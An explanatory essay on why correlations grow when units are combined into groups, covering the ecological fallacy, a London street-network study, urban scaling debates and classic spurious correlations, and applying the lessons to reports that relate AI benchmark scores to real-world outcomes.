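# Why correlations grow when units are combined, and what this means for reports on AI benchmarks

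## What does it mean to correlate groups instead of single cases?

Two measures can be almost unrelated across single cases but closely related once researchers combine the cases into groups. *Why Topology Matters in Predicting Human Activities* (Ma, Omer and colleagues, 2018) reports that the link between street layout and the number of tweets in London rose from below 0.1 to around 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the researchers summed short segments into whole streets. The same can happen with AI benchmarks, the sets of questions or tasks on which researchers test AI models. Results on single questions may be almost unrelated to how useful a model is at work, while average results on whole categories of questions follow its usefulness closely. So a reader who learns that benchmark scores "predict" some real-world result needs to know what the researchers counted as one case.

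### Correlation and R²

The correlation between two measures, written r, is a number from −1 to 1. The points on a graph of the two measures lie exactly on a rising straight line if r is 1, and exactly on a falling one if r is −1. If r is 0, a straight line doesn't help predict one measure from the other.

R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a line fitted on another measure explains. University of Toronto's *The Coefficient of Determination* gives it as one minus a ratio. The top of the ratio is the sum of the squared distances between the outcomes and the line, and the bottom is the sum of the squared distances between the outcomes and their average. A line that fits no better than the average has an R² of 0, and a line through every point has an R² of 1. With a single predictor, R² is the square of r.

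An r of 0.3 therefore gives an R² of 0.09, and an r of 0.95 gives 0.90. With an R² of 0.09, predictions from the line have errors about 95% as large as those from always guessing the average, compared with about 32% as large with an R² of 0.90.

Squaring also makes a rise in correlation look larger. When R² goes from 0.1 to 0.9, it grows ninefold, but r only triples, from about 0.32 to 0.95. Penn State's *Simple Linear Regression* warns that both numbers measure only straight-line relations, so they can be near 0 even when a curved relation is strong.

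### The unit of analysis

Every correlation has a unit of analysis, which is the thing each data point describes, such as a street segment, a whole street, a person or a country. The per-unit correlation is the correlation over the smallest units available. A group-level correlation is a correlation over groups of those units, computed from each group's sums or averages.

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist Robinson distinguished individual correlations from group-level ones, for which "ecological" is an older name. An individual correlation relates properties of indivisible things, such as people's height or income. An ecological correlation relates properties of groups of people, usually percentages but sometimes averages. The two can differ widely. In Robinson's census example, the correlation was 0.203 for people and 0.773 for states.

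*Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of a study that used county-level data on infant mortality, includes a small made-up data set that shows how much the two can differ. Sixteen individuals fall into four groups of four, and each individual has a value on measure A and a value on measure B, listed here in the same order.

| Group | A for the four members | B for the four members | Average A | Average B |
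|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 2 | 3, 0, 2, 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1, 3 | 4, 1, 3, 0 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 2, 4 | 5, 2, 4, 1 | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 3, 5 | 6, 3, 5, 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The correlation between A and B is almost zero (−0.07) across the sixteen individuals, but 0.998 across the four pairs of group averages. Both figures are correct. Within each group, members with a higher A mostly have a lower B, while both measures rise from one group to the next. Across individuals, these two patterns nearly cancel out. Averaging removes the pattern within groups, so only the rise between groups affects the correlation.

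### Sums and averages

Two common ways to turn a group into one data point are to add up its units' values or to average them. If 2, 3 and 7 people sent a tweet on the three segments of a street, the sum is 12 and the average is 4. For a street twice as long, with the counts 2, 3, 7, 2, 3 and 7, the sum is 24 but the average is still 4. Both measures depend on the units' values, but the sum also depends on how many units the group has.

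Percentages count as averages. If a model passes the first and third of three questions and fails the second, its results are 1, 0 and 1, which sum to 2 and average 0.67, or 67% correct. Robinson's illiteracy rates are also averages. A report that gives a model's accuracy on a category of questions uses an average, while a report that counts how many questions the model solved in each category uses a sum.

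### How a benchmark is built

The smallest part of a benchmark is the item, one question or task that the evaluators score separately. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They arranged the results of each right-or-wrong benchmark in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each item. A cell holds 1 if the model got the item right and 0 if it did not.

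Many benchmarks group their items. A task family, for example, is a set of similar tasks that the evaluators report together. METR (2026), an organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, describes a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families, with between 1 and 20 tasks in each. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the suite. In one family, munge_data, the model has to write a program that converts data files from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. Each model typically attempts each task eight times and passes or fails each time. Its score on a single task is therefore already an average of eight attempts, and its full record contains roughly 1,800 passes and failures.

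The highest level of grouping is an overall score for each model. For MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, this is the average accuracy over about 16,000 questions, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). When tasks come in families of different sizes, averaging them requires a choice of weights. If every task counts equally, a family of 16 tasks has sixteen times the influence of a family with one. Another option is to count every family equally. METR compromises by dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a family of one.

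Boundaries matter in the same way when the units being combined are whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines benchmarks into one scale and acknowledges that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the answers to its questions would stay the same.

An overall score also doesn't show how a model's successes are distributed. A model at 50% may pass half the items in every family, or all the items in some families and none in the rest. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly performance spreads across the parts of each of 19 benchmarks and found that some benchmarks were much more even than others. On the uneven ones, the overall score was more likely to overstate how broadly competent a model was.

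The item-level results that would settle such questions are often unavailable. Every benchmark run produces them, but evaluators routinely discard them after computing the overall scores, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), which argues that publishing them should be standard practice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used average scores because item results were not available for many benchmarks. Robinson similarly explained that sociologists of his day wanted to learn about individuals but correlated figures for areas because they had no others.

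### Correlations over items, families and models

A table of models and items allows more than one correlation, and the results bear on different questions.

When the units are items, an analyst can ask what makes a task hard. Kwa and colleagues plotted the models' success rate on each task against the time a skilled person needs to do it. Longer tasks had lower success rates, and a line fitted to the logarithm of human time had an R² of about 0.8. Each success rate was an average over all the models and their repeated runs, so they had already combined a good deal of data before fitting the line.

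Two quantities can also be strongly related over a whole range but only weakly related within part of it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat for tasks that take a person between about 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range, knowing how long a task takes a person doesn't help much in predicting how hard it is for an AI.

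When each data point is a family of tasks, the correlation shows whether the kinds of work in which models score well also tend to rank high on some other measure. There are far fewer data points, perhaps 80 instead of 230, and the differences between tasks in the same family no longer affect the result.

Desai and colleagues ask whether the models that rank high on one benchmark also rank high on another, so the units they correlate are models. Among benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, they often found that benchmarks of different capabilities correlated as strongly as benchmarks of the same capability. One simple explanation would be that some models are better than others at nearly everything. Whatever the reason, a correlation across models does not show which questions a given model will get right or which jobs it will do well.

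A correlation needs both measures for every unit, which sometimes limits the choice between these units. Desai and colleagues could pair any two benchmarks model by model because the same 53 models had scores on all of them. They could not have paired the benchmarks question by question, since question 12 of one benchmark has no counterpart in another.

### Outcomes outside the benchmark

The same difficulty is more severe with real-world outcomes, which people measure in actual use, outside any test. For example, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, an AI developer, processed more contracts as AI agents spread through the firm. Nobody can assign a processed contract to one benchmark item, so to compare scores with outcomes, an analyst has to find a larger unit to which both belong.

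One such unit is the deployment category, a class of real use, such as an occupation or a type of request, to which an analyst assigns scores or outcomes. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) matched conversations with its model Claude to work tasks, then matched each task to the occupation that typically performs it. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) put 35% of Claude.ai conversations under computer and mathematical occupations.

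Some benchmarks are divided into groups that can be matched to outcome data. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which is built from the work of experienced professionals, covers 44 occupations in 9 sectors of the American economy. An analyst could average a model's scores within each occupation and correlate the averages with an outcome for the same occupations. The correlation would use 44 points, or 9 if the outcome were available only by sector.

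### Why the correlation can rise, and where the error lies

Several things can push a group-level correlation above the per-unit one:

- **Size effect:** two group totals can correlate merely because both grow with the number of units in the group.
- **Noise averaging:** random errors in single units partly cancel in an average, so that a relation they had blurred shows more clearly.
- **Choice of groups:** the same units, sorted into other groups or into fewer and larger ones, can give a different correlation.

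A group-level correlation can be higher than the individual-level one and still be correct. The 0.998 in the sixteen-person example correctly describes the four groups. Taking a group-level correlation as evidence of the same relation among the groups' members is an error called the ecological fallacy. *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* also calls it "aggregation bias" and "cross-level bias".

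Suppose a model passes six of the ten items in a family, and people who give it the same ten jobs at work accept six of the results. The accepted jobs could be the same six it passed, or they could include as few as two of those, along with all four it failed. Either way, the pass rate and the acceptance rate for the group are both 60%.

Anthropic's June report correctly presents a group-level correlation as a fact about types of output. Across types such as translations, scripts and websites, the average freedom that users leave to Claude rises with the amount of text it processes (r = 0.68, or an R² of 0.46). This is not evidence that, among people building websites, those who leave Claude more freedom also use more computing, though that may well be true.

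Robinson went further and hoped to end "meaningless correlations" between areas. His argument depends on the premise that the researchers who computed them wanted to know about individual people. It is strong when that premise is true, but the premise isn't always true. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes the opposite habit among epidemiologists, who since Robinson have tended to treat associations between individuals as inherently closer to the truth than associations between groups. A correlation across kinds of work is the right sort of evidence for a company deciding which kinds of work to give an AI model, but an employee deciding whether to trust the model with a particular contract needs evidence about single contracts.

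## What did the London street study find?

Ma and colleagues wanted to show that the pattern of connections among whole streets predicts where people go, but that measurements of the short stretches between junctions do not. The rise in R² from below 0.1 to around 0.9 is part of their evidence. But the 0.9 comes from the best of nine study areas, and much of the rise may be due to some streets being longer than others.

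### Segments, streets and tweets

The researchers took their map from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, and collected 165,963 tweets with a recorded location from 1 to 8 June 2014. They assigned each tweet to the nearest street within 10 metres and left out tweets with no street that close. They used the number of tweets on each street to measure human activity there.

The smallest unit in the study is the street segment, the stretch between one junction and the next. London's 89,495 segments make up 29,609 "natural streets", or about three segments per street. *Self-organized Natural Roads for Predicting Traffic Flow* (Jiang, Zhao and Yin, 2008) explains how a program joins segments into streets without using street names. At each end of a segment, the program adds the neighbour that continues most nearly straight ahead, and it keeps extending the street until the smallest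 available turn exceeds a limit such as 45 degrees.

For comparison, Ma and colleagues also covered the city with axial lines, the longest straight lines of sight along its streets. A gently curving road can be a single natural street but needs several axial lines. Crossings divided London's 49,409 axial lines into 250,652 segments.

Five of the nine study areas, Z1 to Z5, are nested, from the city centre (Z1) to the whole of London (Z5). The researchers chose the other four, N1 to N4, because tweets were concentrated there.

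### Connectivity, closeness and betweenness

A street's connectivity is the number of other streets that meet it. In the Swedish neighbourhood that Ma and colleagues use as an example, a ring road has a connectivity of 24, while most streets have a connectivity of 1.

Closeness measures how near a place is to all the others in the network. It is one divided by the average distance to them, so a segment in the middle of town scores higher than one on the outskirts. Betweenness measures how often a place lies on the shortest route between two others. A segment leading to the only bridge over a river would have high betweenness even if it were far from the centre.

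Both measures depend on how distance is defined, and the researchers tried four definitions: length in metres, number of turns, total angle turned, and a "point-based" version that treats all segments of the same street as directly linked. Each segment therefore had four closeness scores and four betweenness scores. They scored each whole street by adding up the scores of its segments.

### Before and after summing

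The table gives the R² between each measure and the number of tweets. Ranges run from the lowest to the highest R² across the four definitions of distance.

| Area | Closeness, single segments | Closeness, summed over natural streets | Betweenness, summed over natural streets | Closeness, summed over axial lines | Connectivity of natural streets (no summing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z1 (centre) | 0.014–0.111 | 0.85–0.87 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.41–0.42 | 0.85 |
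| Z2 | 0.006–0.023 | 0.68–0.71 | 0.20–0.53 | 0.24–0.27 | 0.62 |
| Z3 | 0.007–0.017 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.10–0.44 | 0.18–0.21 | 0.57 |
| Z4 | 0.004–0.010 | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.39 | 0.14–0.16 | 0.51 |
| Z5 (all London) | 0.003–0.006 | 0.54–0.57 | 0.09–0.37 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.36 |
| N1 | 0–0.002 | 0.41–0.43 | 0.06–0.56 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.39 |
| N2 | 0–0.004 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.29–0.52 | 0.16–0.17 | 0.67 |
| N3 | 0–0.015 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.65–0.76 | 0.24–0.26 | 0.83 |
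| N4 | 0.012–0.056 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.28–0.94 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.89 |

For single segments, the two measures explain very little of the variation in where people tweet. The study has 144 R² values for single segments, covering both kinds of segment, both measures and all four definitions of distance, and only one of them, 0.111 in Z1, is above 0.1. Sparse data may be part of the reason. Even if every tweet was matched to a street, there were fewer than two per segment on average, so chance had a large influence on the counts.

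Ma and colleagues did find some other parts of London where the betweenness of single line segments was closely related to tweets, as earlier researchers had. They excluded these areas because too few tweets came from them, and they attributed the good fit to chance.

Summing the scores over natural streets raises R² everywhere, though by very different amounts. With summed closeness, R² passes 0.9 only in N4. It reaches about 0.55 for London as a whole and only a little over 0.4 in N1, one of the two largest clusters of tweets. With summed betweenness, R² is usually lower and depends heavily on how distance is defined. In N4, it is 0.94 with distance in metres but 0.28 with angles. Nearly every area in the study therefore falls short of the rise "from 0.1 to 0.9".

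### The authors' explanation

Ma and colleagues explain the rise by what they call scaling, meaning that a city has far more poorly connected streets than well-connected ones. This hierarchy is clear among whole streets, where London's best-connected natural street meets 243 others and a great many meet only one or two. The hierarchy is hard to see among segments, because most touch four or five others and none touches more than 11. Ma and colleagues argue that because human activity is just as unevenly spread, only a measure with the same hierarchy can predict it. Adding up closeness scores along each street restores both the hierarchy and the correlation.

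They limit the claim to collective behaviour. Street layout predicts how many people come to each street, but not the route any one person takes. They think people's reasons for choosing a route hardly matter.

A simulation supports this last point. Jiang and Jia (2009), in *Agent-based Simulation of Human Movement Shaped by the Underlying Street Structure*, simulated walkers on maps of central London, some heading for destinations and others moving at random. The random walkers reproduced the observed traffic at least as well as the purposeful ones, with average correlations of 0.76 for pedestrians and 0.81 for vehicles. So street layout does seem to shape traffic largely independently of human psychology. But this doesn't show that connections are the feature of the layout that matters, because random walkers also spend more time on long streets. Jiang and Jia note that a longer segment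 collects more "footprints" from the same number of passers-by.

The hierarchy depends partly on how a researcher joins the street segments. Masucci, Stanilov and Batty (2013), in *Exploring the Evolution of London's Street Network in the Information Space*, compared two joining rules on London's streets. The first used only angles, much like the rule behind natural streets, and produced the often-reported "scale-free" pattern, in which streets have no typical number of connections. The second also kept major and minor roads apart, and the pattern disappeared, so they called it an artefact of the first rule. Connectivity still varied more than a hundredfold, so a weaker hierarchy remains, which may be enough for Ma and colleagues' argument.

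### Street size as a rival explanation

A more mundane explanation is the size effect. A street with more segments has more closeness scores to add up and more room for people to tweet. Ma and colleagues don't test this explanation, so it is an inference from their tables and other studies of streets.

The definition of distance matters little after summing. In Z1, the R² for single segments is 0.014 when distance means metres and 0.111 when it means turns. For the sums, the figures are 0.85 and 0.86, and the R² values for the four definitions differ by at most 0.04 in any area. This is what we would expect if the sums mainly counted segments, since a street has the same number of segments however distance is measured. The agreement isn't conclusive, because all four definitions probably also give higher scores to segments near the centre, where people tweet more.

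Closeness also varies too little across London to affect a sum much. Masucci, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Random planar graphs and the London street network*, calculated the average distance from each junction in London to all the others. The most common value was around 18 kilometres and the highest about 40, so even the most remote junction has nearly half the closeness of a typical one. If segments behave like junctions, a street of ten segments in the most remote location would have a higher total than a street of four in a typical location.

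Streets, by contrast, differ greatly in size. *Street Hierarchies* (2008) reports that the top 20% of streets in the Swedish city of Gävle account for about 60% of the total length. In data like these, a few very long streets can largely determine the R². Jiang and Jia took the fourth root of their most uneven measures before correlating them, which reduces the influence of extreme cases. Ma and colleagues don't mention doing this.

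Lagesse (2015), in *Lire les Lignes de la Ville*, found something very similar in Avignon, Paris, Barcelona and Manhattan. For each joined street, she added up a closeness-like score for all the streets that crossed it. These totals were so close to the number of crossing streets that she concluded that summing the scores amounted to counting the streets. She summed over crossing streets rather than a street's own segments, but the same thing could easily happen in London.

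The most telling comparison comes from an earlier study of traffic on Swedish roads by Jiang, Zhao and Yin, one of whom also worked on the London study. They scored each road's closeness in two ways. The R² with traffic was below 0.20 when they treated the road as a single unit and measured its closeness to other roads, but about 0.8 when they measured closeness at points along the road and added up the results. Both methods use whole roads and the connections between them, so both should benefit if those are what matters, but only the second score automatically grows with the size of the road.

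Jiang, Zhao and Yin were surprised by the improvement and said they could not explain it satisfactorily. They suspected the modifiable areal unit problem, the tendency of statistics to change when researchers combine small areas or lines into larger ones, and called for further investigation. The London paper uses the same summing method but doesn't revisit that possible explanation.

### Evidence against the rival reading

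The weak results for axial lines don't fit this explanation well. An axial line has about five segments on average, so its summed closeness should also grow with its size, and longer lines should have more room for tweets. Yet the R² for all London is only 0.10 to 0.12, so size doesn't guarantee a high correlation.

Perhaps the number of segments is a poor guide to the size of an axial line. Axial lines approximate the street map with straight lines that often cross, which is presumably why they break into almost three times as many segments as the streets do. A line could have many segments because it crosses many others, without having much room for tweets. The four definitions of closeness also agree to within 0.03 for axial lines in every area. So the sums may well amount to segment counts here too, except that the count has little to do with tweets.

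Connectivity seems to be a more serious objection. In Z1, it has an R² of 0.85 with tweets. A street's connectivity is a single number that describes the whole street, so summing cannot have inflated it.

But connectivity is close to a measure of size. Ma and colleagues divided their streets into segments at junctions, so a street of ten segments has nine junctions along its length. At least one other street meets it at each junction, so its connectivity will normally be nine or more. Kalapala, Sanwalani and colleagues, in *Scale Invariance in Road Networks*, describe the equivalent measure for national road networks as the number of intersections a road is involved in. In all four of Lagesse's cities, a street's length, number of segments and number of connections were so strongly correlated that she treated them as one characteristic. London was not among the four, but Masucci, Smith and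 colleagues observe that its long roads connect to many others and its short ones to very few.

The 0.85 therefore fits the size explanation as well as it fits the paper's own. It also weakens the paper's claim that connections matter and lengths do not. If well-connected streets are mostly long, a measure that formally excludes length still largely reflects it.

Some results suggest that size isn't the only factor. In N1, summed betweenness based on metres has an R² of 0.56, well above the 0.41 to 0.43 for summed closeness. A count of segments could hardly explain that gap, so the routes that pass along a street probably matter there. Across all of London, summed closeness does much better than connectivity (about 0.55 against 0.36), perhaps because it also reflects how central a street is.

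Closeness can also correlate fairly well with traffic without any summing of scores. Jiang and Jia found that, at four sites in central London, the closeness of whole axial lines had an average R² of 0.48 with observed pedestrian traffic and 0.59 with observed vehicle traffic. On their larger Swedish network, its R² with simulated traffic was only 0.13 to 0.26, compared with 0.57 to 0.75 for connectivity.

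Street size probably explains much of the rise in London, particularly for closeness, but the published tables cannot show how much.

### The missing test

A simple regression would largely settle the matter. It would predict the number of tweets on each street from the street's number of segments alone, without closeness or betweenness. If this size-only baseline had an R² near 0.85 in Z1, the closeness scores would have contributed almost nothing to the result there. If the R² were 0.4, most of the fit would have come from something other than size, and the paper's explanation would look much stronger.

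Ma and colleagues report no such regression, either on the number of segments or on street length. Nobody else seems to have run one or criticised the summing in print since their paper came out in a journal in 2019, although a reanalysis in a thesis or a specialist journal could easily have gone unnoticed. In *The cityseer Python package for pedestrian-scale network-based urban analysis*, Simons (2021) warns that, as a rule of thumb, correlations strengthen as the units of a spatial analysis get larger, but he does not discuss the London study.

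The test would not require new data, because Ma and colleagues shared their London data online. They first worked with traffic records from Dublin, but switched to London tweets because they could not make the Dublin records public. They say the Dublin records led to exactly the same conclusions.

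## Why can totals correlate when the units do not?

Across the US states, total federal income tax in 1988 and total federal funds and grants in 1989 correlate at more than 0.95. California ranks first on both lists and New York second, and so on down to the small states. *Correlation Artifacts*, a set of notes for a statistics course, attributes the correlation essentially to population. A state with more people pays more tax and receives more federal money, whether or not the people who pay the most also receive the most.

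This is the size effect, which probably explains much of the rise in London. It can produce a correlation near 1 between totals even when the per-unit correlation is 0.

### The formula

Suppose that groups contain different numbers of units, and that each unit has a value on two measures, X and Y. Suppose also that a unit's values have nothing to do with the size of its group or with the values of other units. The correlation between the group totals is then:

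r = (ρ·cx·cy + V) / √((cx² + V)(cy² + V))

Here ρ is the per-unit correlation. The term cx is the standard deviation of X (roughly, how far a typical value lies from the average) divided by the average of X, and cy is the same ratio for Y. V reflects how much the groups differ in size. It is the variance of the group sizes (their standard deviation squared) divided by the average group size.

The formula comes from splitting the variation in the totals into two parts. If n is the number of units in a group, E[n] the average group size, σx the standard deviation of X and μx its average, then:

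Variance of the X totals = E[n]·σx² + Var(n)·μx²

The first term comes from the units' values. The variances of independent values add, so the sum of ten units has ten times the variance of one unit. The second term comes from the group sizes. Each extra unit adds μx to the total on average, so a group with 50 more units has a total about 50·μx higher.

The covariance of two measures is the average product of their distances from their own averages, and it is positive when the two tend to be high together. For the totals, it also has two parts:

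Covariance of the totals = E[n]·ρ·σx·σy + Var(n)·μx·μy

The first part reflects the relation between X and Y among the units. The second part doesn't contain ρ. It arises because large groups have high totals on both measures simply by being large.

A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Dividing the top and bottom by E[n]·μx·μy replaces each σ with a c and Var(n) with V, which gives the formula above.

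If all the groups have the same number of units, V is 0 and the formula reduces to ρ, so summing does not change the correlation. If V is much larger than cx² and cy², the top and bottom of the fraction are both close to V, and the correlation between the totals is close to 1 whatever ρ is.

This happens only if both averages are positive. If X averages zero, as a measure of gains and losses might, extra units add nothing to its total on average, so there is no size effect.

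For example, let cx be 0.2 and cy be 2, so that X varies little from unit to unit and Y varies a lot. If the groups have 100 units on average, with a standard deviation of 60, V is 60² / 100 = 36. If ρ is 0, the correlation of the totals is 36 / √(36.04 × 40), or about 0.95, and R² is about 0.90.

The table gives the R² of the totals for other group sizes and values of ρ. In every row except the first, the standard deviation of the group sizes is 60% of their average.

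| Groups | V | R² if ρ = −0.3 | R² if ρ = 0 | R² if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same size | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 10 units on average | 3.6 | 0.438 | 0.468 | 0.500 |
| 100 units on average | 36 | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 units on average | 360 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.990 |

With groups of about 100 units, the per-unit correlation ρ hardly affects the R² between totals, which would be 0.88 if ρ were −1 and 0.92 if ρ were 1. An analyst who sees only the totals would struggle to tell whether X and Y rise together among the units, move in opposite directions or are unrelated.

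The size effect also gets stronger as the groups get larger, even if the relative differences in their sizes stay the same. This is because random differences between units partly cancel out in a large group, but the differences in group size remain.

The formula covers only the size effect, so it can't explain why the correlation rose among the sixteen people in *Bats, bugs, and babies*, whose groups were all the same size. That correlation rose because members of the same group resembled one another, and the formula assumes they don't.

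### Five benchmark categories

The same thing can happen with a benchmark. In this invented example, a model attempts tasks in five categories, and an analyst wants to know whether its scores predict how many working hours it saves people in each category.

| Category | Tasks | Pass rate | Hours saved per task | Tasks passed | Total hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 6 | 10 |
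| B | 20 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 8 | 28 |
| C | 40 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 20 | 36 |
| D | 80 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 44 | 88 |
| E | 160 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 72 | 192 |

The number of tasks passed predicts the total hours saved with an R² of about 0.96. A report could truthfully say that benchmark results account for about 96% of the variation in time saved.

But the number of tasks in each category, without any scores, gives an R² of about 0.99, slightly higher than the scores give. This is the size-only baseline. If the model had passed half the tasks in every category, the number passed would have been proportional to the number of tasks, and the R² would also have been about 0.99. So the number of tasks passed would have seemed to predict the hours saved better for a model that was equally good at everything than it does for this one.

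The correlation between the rates is about −0.74. The model saves the most time per task in category B, where its pass rate is lowest, and relatively little in category A, where its pass rate is highest. With only five points, unrelated measures would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 15% of the time, so this isn't good evidence that higher scores go with smaller savings. But the table contains no sign that the model saves more time per task where it scores better, which is what a reader would probably take the 0.96 to mean.

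The two totals don't have to count the same units. Suppose a benchmark has more tasks for occupations with more workers, and the outcome is the hours saved by all workers in each occupation. Larger occupations would then tend to have higher totals on both measures, even though one total comes from tasks and the other from people. This source of correlation would disappear if the number of tasks were unrelated to the number of workers.

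### Output and population in American cities

City economies are a real example where the size effect is easy to calculate. In 2007, Luís Bettencourt, José Lobo, Geoffrey West and colleagues reported that a city's total output rises as a power of its population, so multiplying the population by some factor multiplies output by that factor raised to a fixed exponent. In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, Shalizi (2011) repeated the analysis for 366 US metropolitan areas, which include cities and the surrounding counties from which people commute.

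He got the same exponent, about 1.12, so output per head is about 9% higher in a city twice as large. The R² between the logarithms of total output and population was 0.96. When he replaced total output with output per head, the R² fell to 0.24.

Both results come from effectively the same line. The logarithm of output per head is the logarithm of total output minus the logarithm of population. Subtracting the logarithm of population from both sides of the equation lowers the slope from 1.12 to 0.12 but leaves every city's distance from the line unchanged. The typical error is about 26% of a city's output in both cases. The highest output per head is only 5.2 times the lowest. Total output varies much more because some cities are far more populous than others, so the same errors make up a much smaller share of its variation.

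Predicting the same output per head for every city gives a typical error of about 30%. Knowing the population therefore reduces the error only from 30% to 26%, which is hard to guess from an R² of 0.96.

Shalizi also calculated what the R² for totals would be if output per head had nothing to do with population. In that case, the variance of the logarithm of total output would be the sum of two separate variances, one for population and one for output per head. Population's share of that sum is:

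R² = Var(ln N) / (Var(ln N) + Var(ln y))

Here N is population, y is output per head and ln is the natural logarithm. For these cities, the result is 0.94. So nearly all of the 0.96 would have appeared even if people in large cities produced no more than people in small ones.

He also simulated cities with the real populations but with output per head that levels off in very large cities. A power law fitted to the simulated totals typically had an exponent of 1.12 and an R² of 0.96, just as in the real data. So we can't tell from the totals whether output per head levels off or rises without limit.

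He accepts that output per head tends to be higher in larger cities, but attributes this to the specialised industries that cluster there, such as finance and professional services. In the 133 cities with complete data, the shares of four such industries, together with population, gave an R² of about 0.39 for output per head. Once he accounted for these shares, population made almost no difference.

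### The reply from urban-scaling researchers

Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013), in *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, respond to several of these points. They agree that other curves usually fit the data as well as a power law does, but object that one alternative, a logarithmic curve, makes absurd predictions for small towns. Fitted to murders in Brazilian metropolitan areas, it predicts none in a town of 14,454 people, although such towns do have murders. This is a good reason to prefer a power law to that particular curve, but it has no bearing on how much of the R² comes from population.

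Bettencourt and colleagues also defend the use of totals. They argue that no average person or place can represent a city, because it contains rich and poor districts, business centres and suburbs. In their view, researchers should start from the city as a whole and treat figures per head as constructed from the totals. This is a reasonable argument for studying whole cities instead of neighbourhoods. But output per head also describes the whole city, and they accept that in many analyses it contains the same information about averages as the total does. They don't address the calculation that gives 0.94.

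Their objection to the industry analysis is stronger. Larger cities have more specialised industries, so they consider it "redundant" to explain a city's productivity by its mix of industries. If population growth brings in these industries, controlling for them removes part of the effect of population. Shalizi had considered this and found it implausible, because it would mean that an influx of people automatically changes a city's industries. The disagreement is about what causes high output per head, which the R² for totals can't show.

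Some later work suggests that many measures may have no size advantage to explain. According to *Tomography of scaling* (2019), a proportional relation often fits urban data about as well as a power law and needs one fewer parameter. It cites British research in which many urban indicators rose in proportion to population regardless of how the researchers drew the city boundaries. If a total is exactly proportional to population on average, the figure per head does not depend on population, but the R² for the totals would still be very high.

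### Very large groups and logarithms

A few very large groups can largely determine R² because R² uses squared distances from the average. A group ten times as far from the average as another counts a hundred times as much. In the five-category example, category E accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in total hours saved.

City populations are even more uneven. *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016) notes that they follow Zipf's law, which means the second-largest city has about half the population of the largest, the third-largest has about a third, and so on. Among 100 groups with exactly these proportions, the largest accounts for about 66% of the variation in size and the top three for about 86%. A line that passes close to those three will have a high R² even if its predictions for the other 97 are wrong by a large percentage.

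Taking logarithms of the totals reduces this problem. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 10 to 20 is the same as the distance from 1,000 to 2,000, so the largest groups are no longer so far from the rest. The largest of the 100 groups then accounts for only about 16% of the variation in size.

Taking logarithms does not remove the size effect. A total is the number of units multiplied by their average, so its logarithm is the logarithm of the number of units plus the logarithm of their average. The first term is in the logarithms of both totals. In the five-category example, taking logarithms of everything lowers the R² for tasks passed from 0.96 to 0.93 and for the number of tasks from 0.99 to 0.98, so the number of tasks is still the better predictor. Shalizi's figures of 0.96 and 0.94 were also on a logarithmic scale.

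Zero has no logarithm, so an analyst has to decide what to do with a category in which the model passes no tasks. Bettencourt and colleagues discuss the same problem with small cities that have no murders or patents in a given year, and recommend modelling the probability of such events instead of treating a zero as the city's true rate. *Is this scaling nonlinear?* adds that the estimated exponent depends heavily on how a researcher models the scatter around the line, because the scatter is large and differs between small and large cities.

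### Pearson's bones and Neyman's storks

Statisticians have known about this kind of problem since the 1890s, although they first described it for ratios, not totals. In 1897, Karl Pearson showed that two ratios can correlate merely because they share a denominator, and he called this "spurious correlation". *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule* (Aldrich, 1995) traces how Pearson and Udny Yule developed the main interpretations of correlation and studied cases where those interpretations fail.

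Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* illustrates this with bones. Suppose a researcher measures three kinds of bone and then randomly groups the measurements in threes, one of each kind, so that the bones in a group come from different skeletons. The lengths of the first two bones are unrelated. But if the researcher divides each of them by the length of the third, the two ratios will probably correlate at close to 0.5, because both are larger when the third bone is short and smaller when it is long.

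The textbook's approximate formula for this correlation is:

r = v3² / √((v1² + v3²)(v2² + v3²))

Each v is the standard deviation of one bone's length divided by its average. If all three are equal, r is 0.5. The formula is the same as the one for the size effect, with ρ set to 0 and V replaced by v3². In both, the top of the fraction contains only the variation the two measures share, and each bracket below adds one measure's own variation to it. The shared factor is a divisor for the bones and the number of units for the totals, but it produces a correlation in much the same way.

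*Ratios* (2007) recounts the best-known example of the problem, in which the statistician Jerzy Neyman imagined a researcher comparing the numbers of storks and babies in different counties. His invented data cover 54 counties, each with 10,000 to 60,000 women of child-bearing age. Among counties with the same number of women, those with more storks have no more babies on average. But larger counties have more of both, so the two totals correlate at about 0.83.

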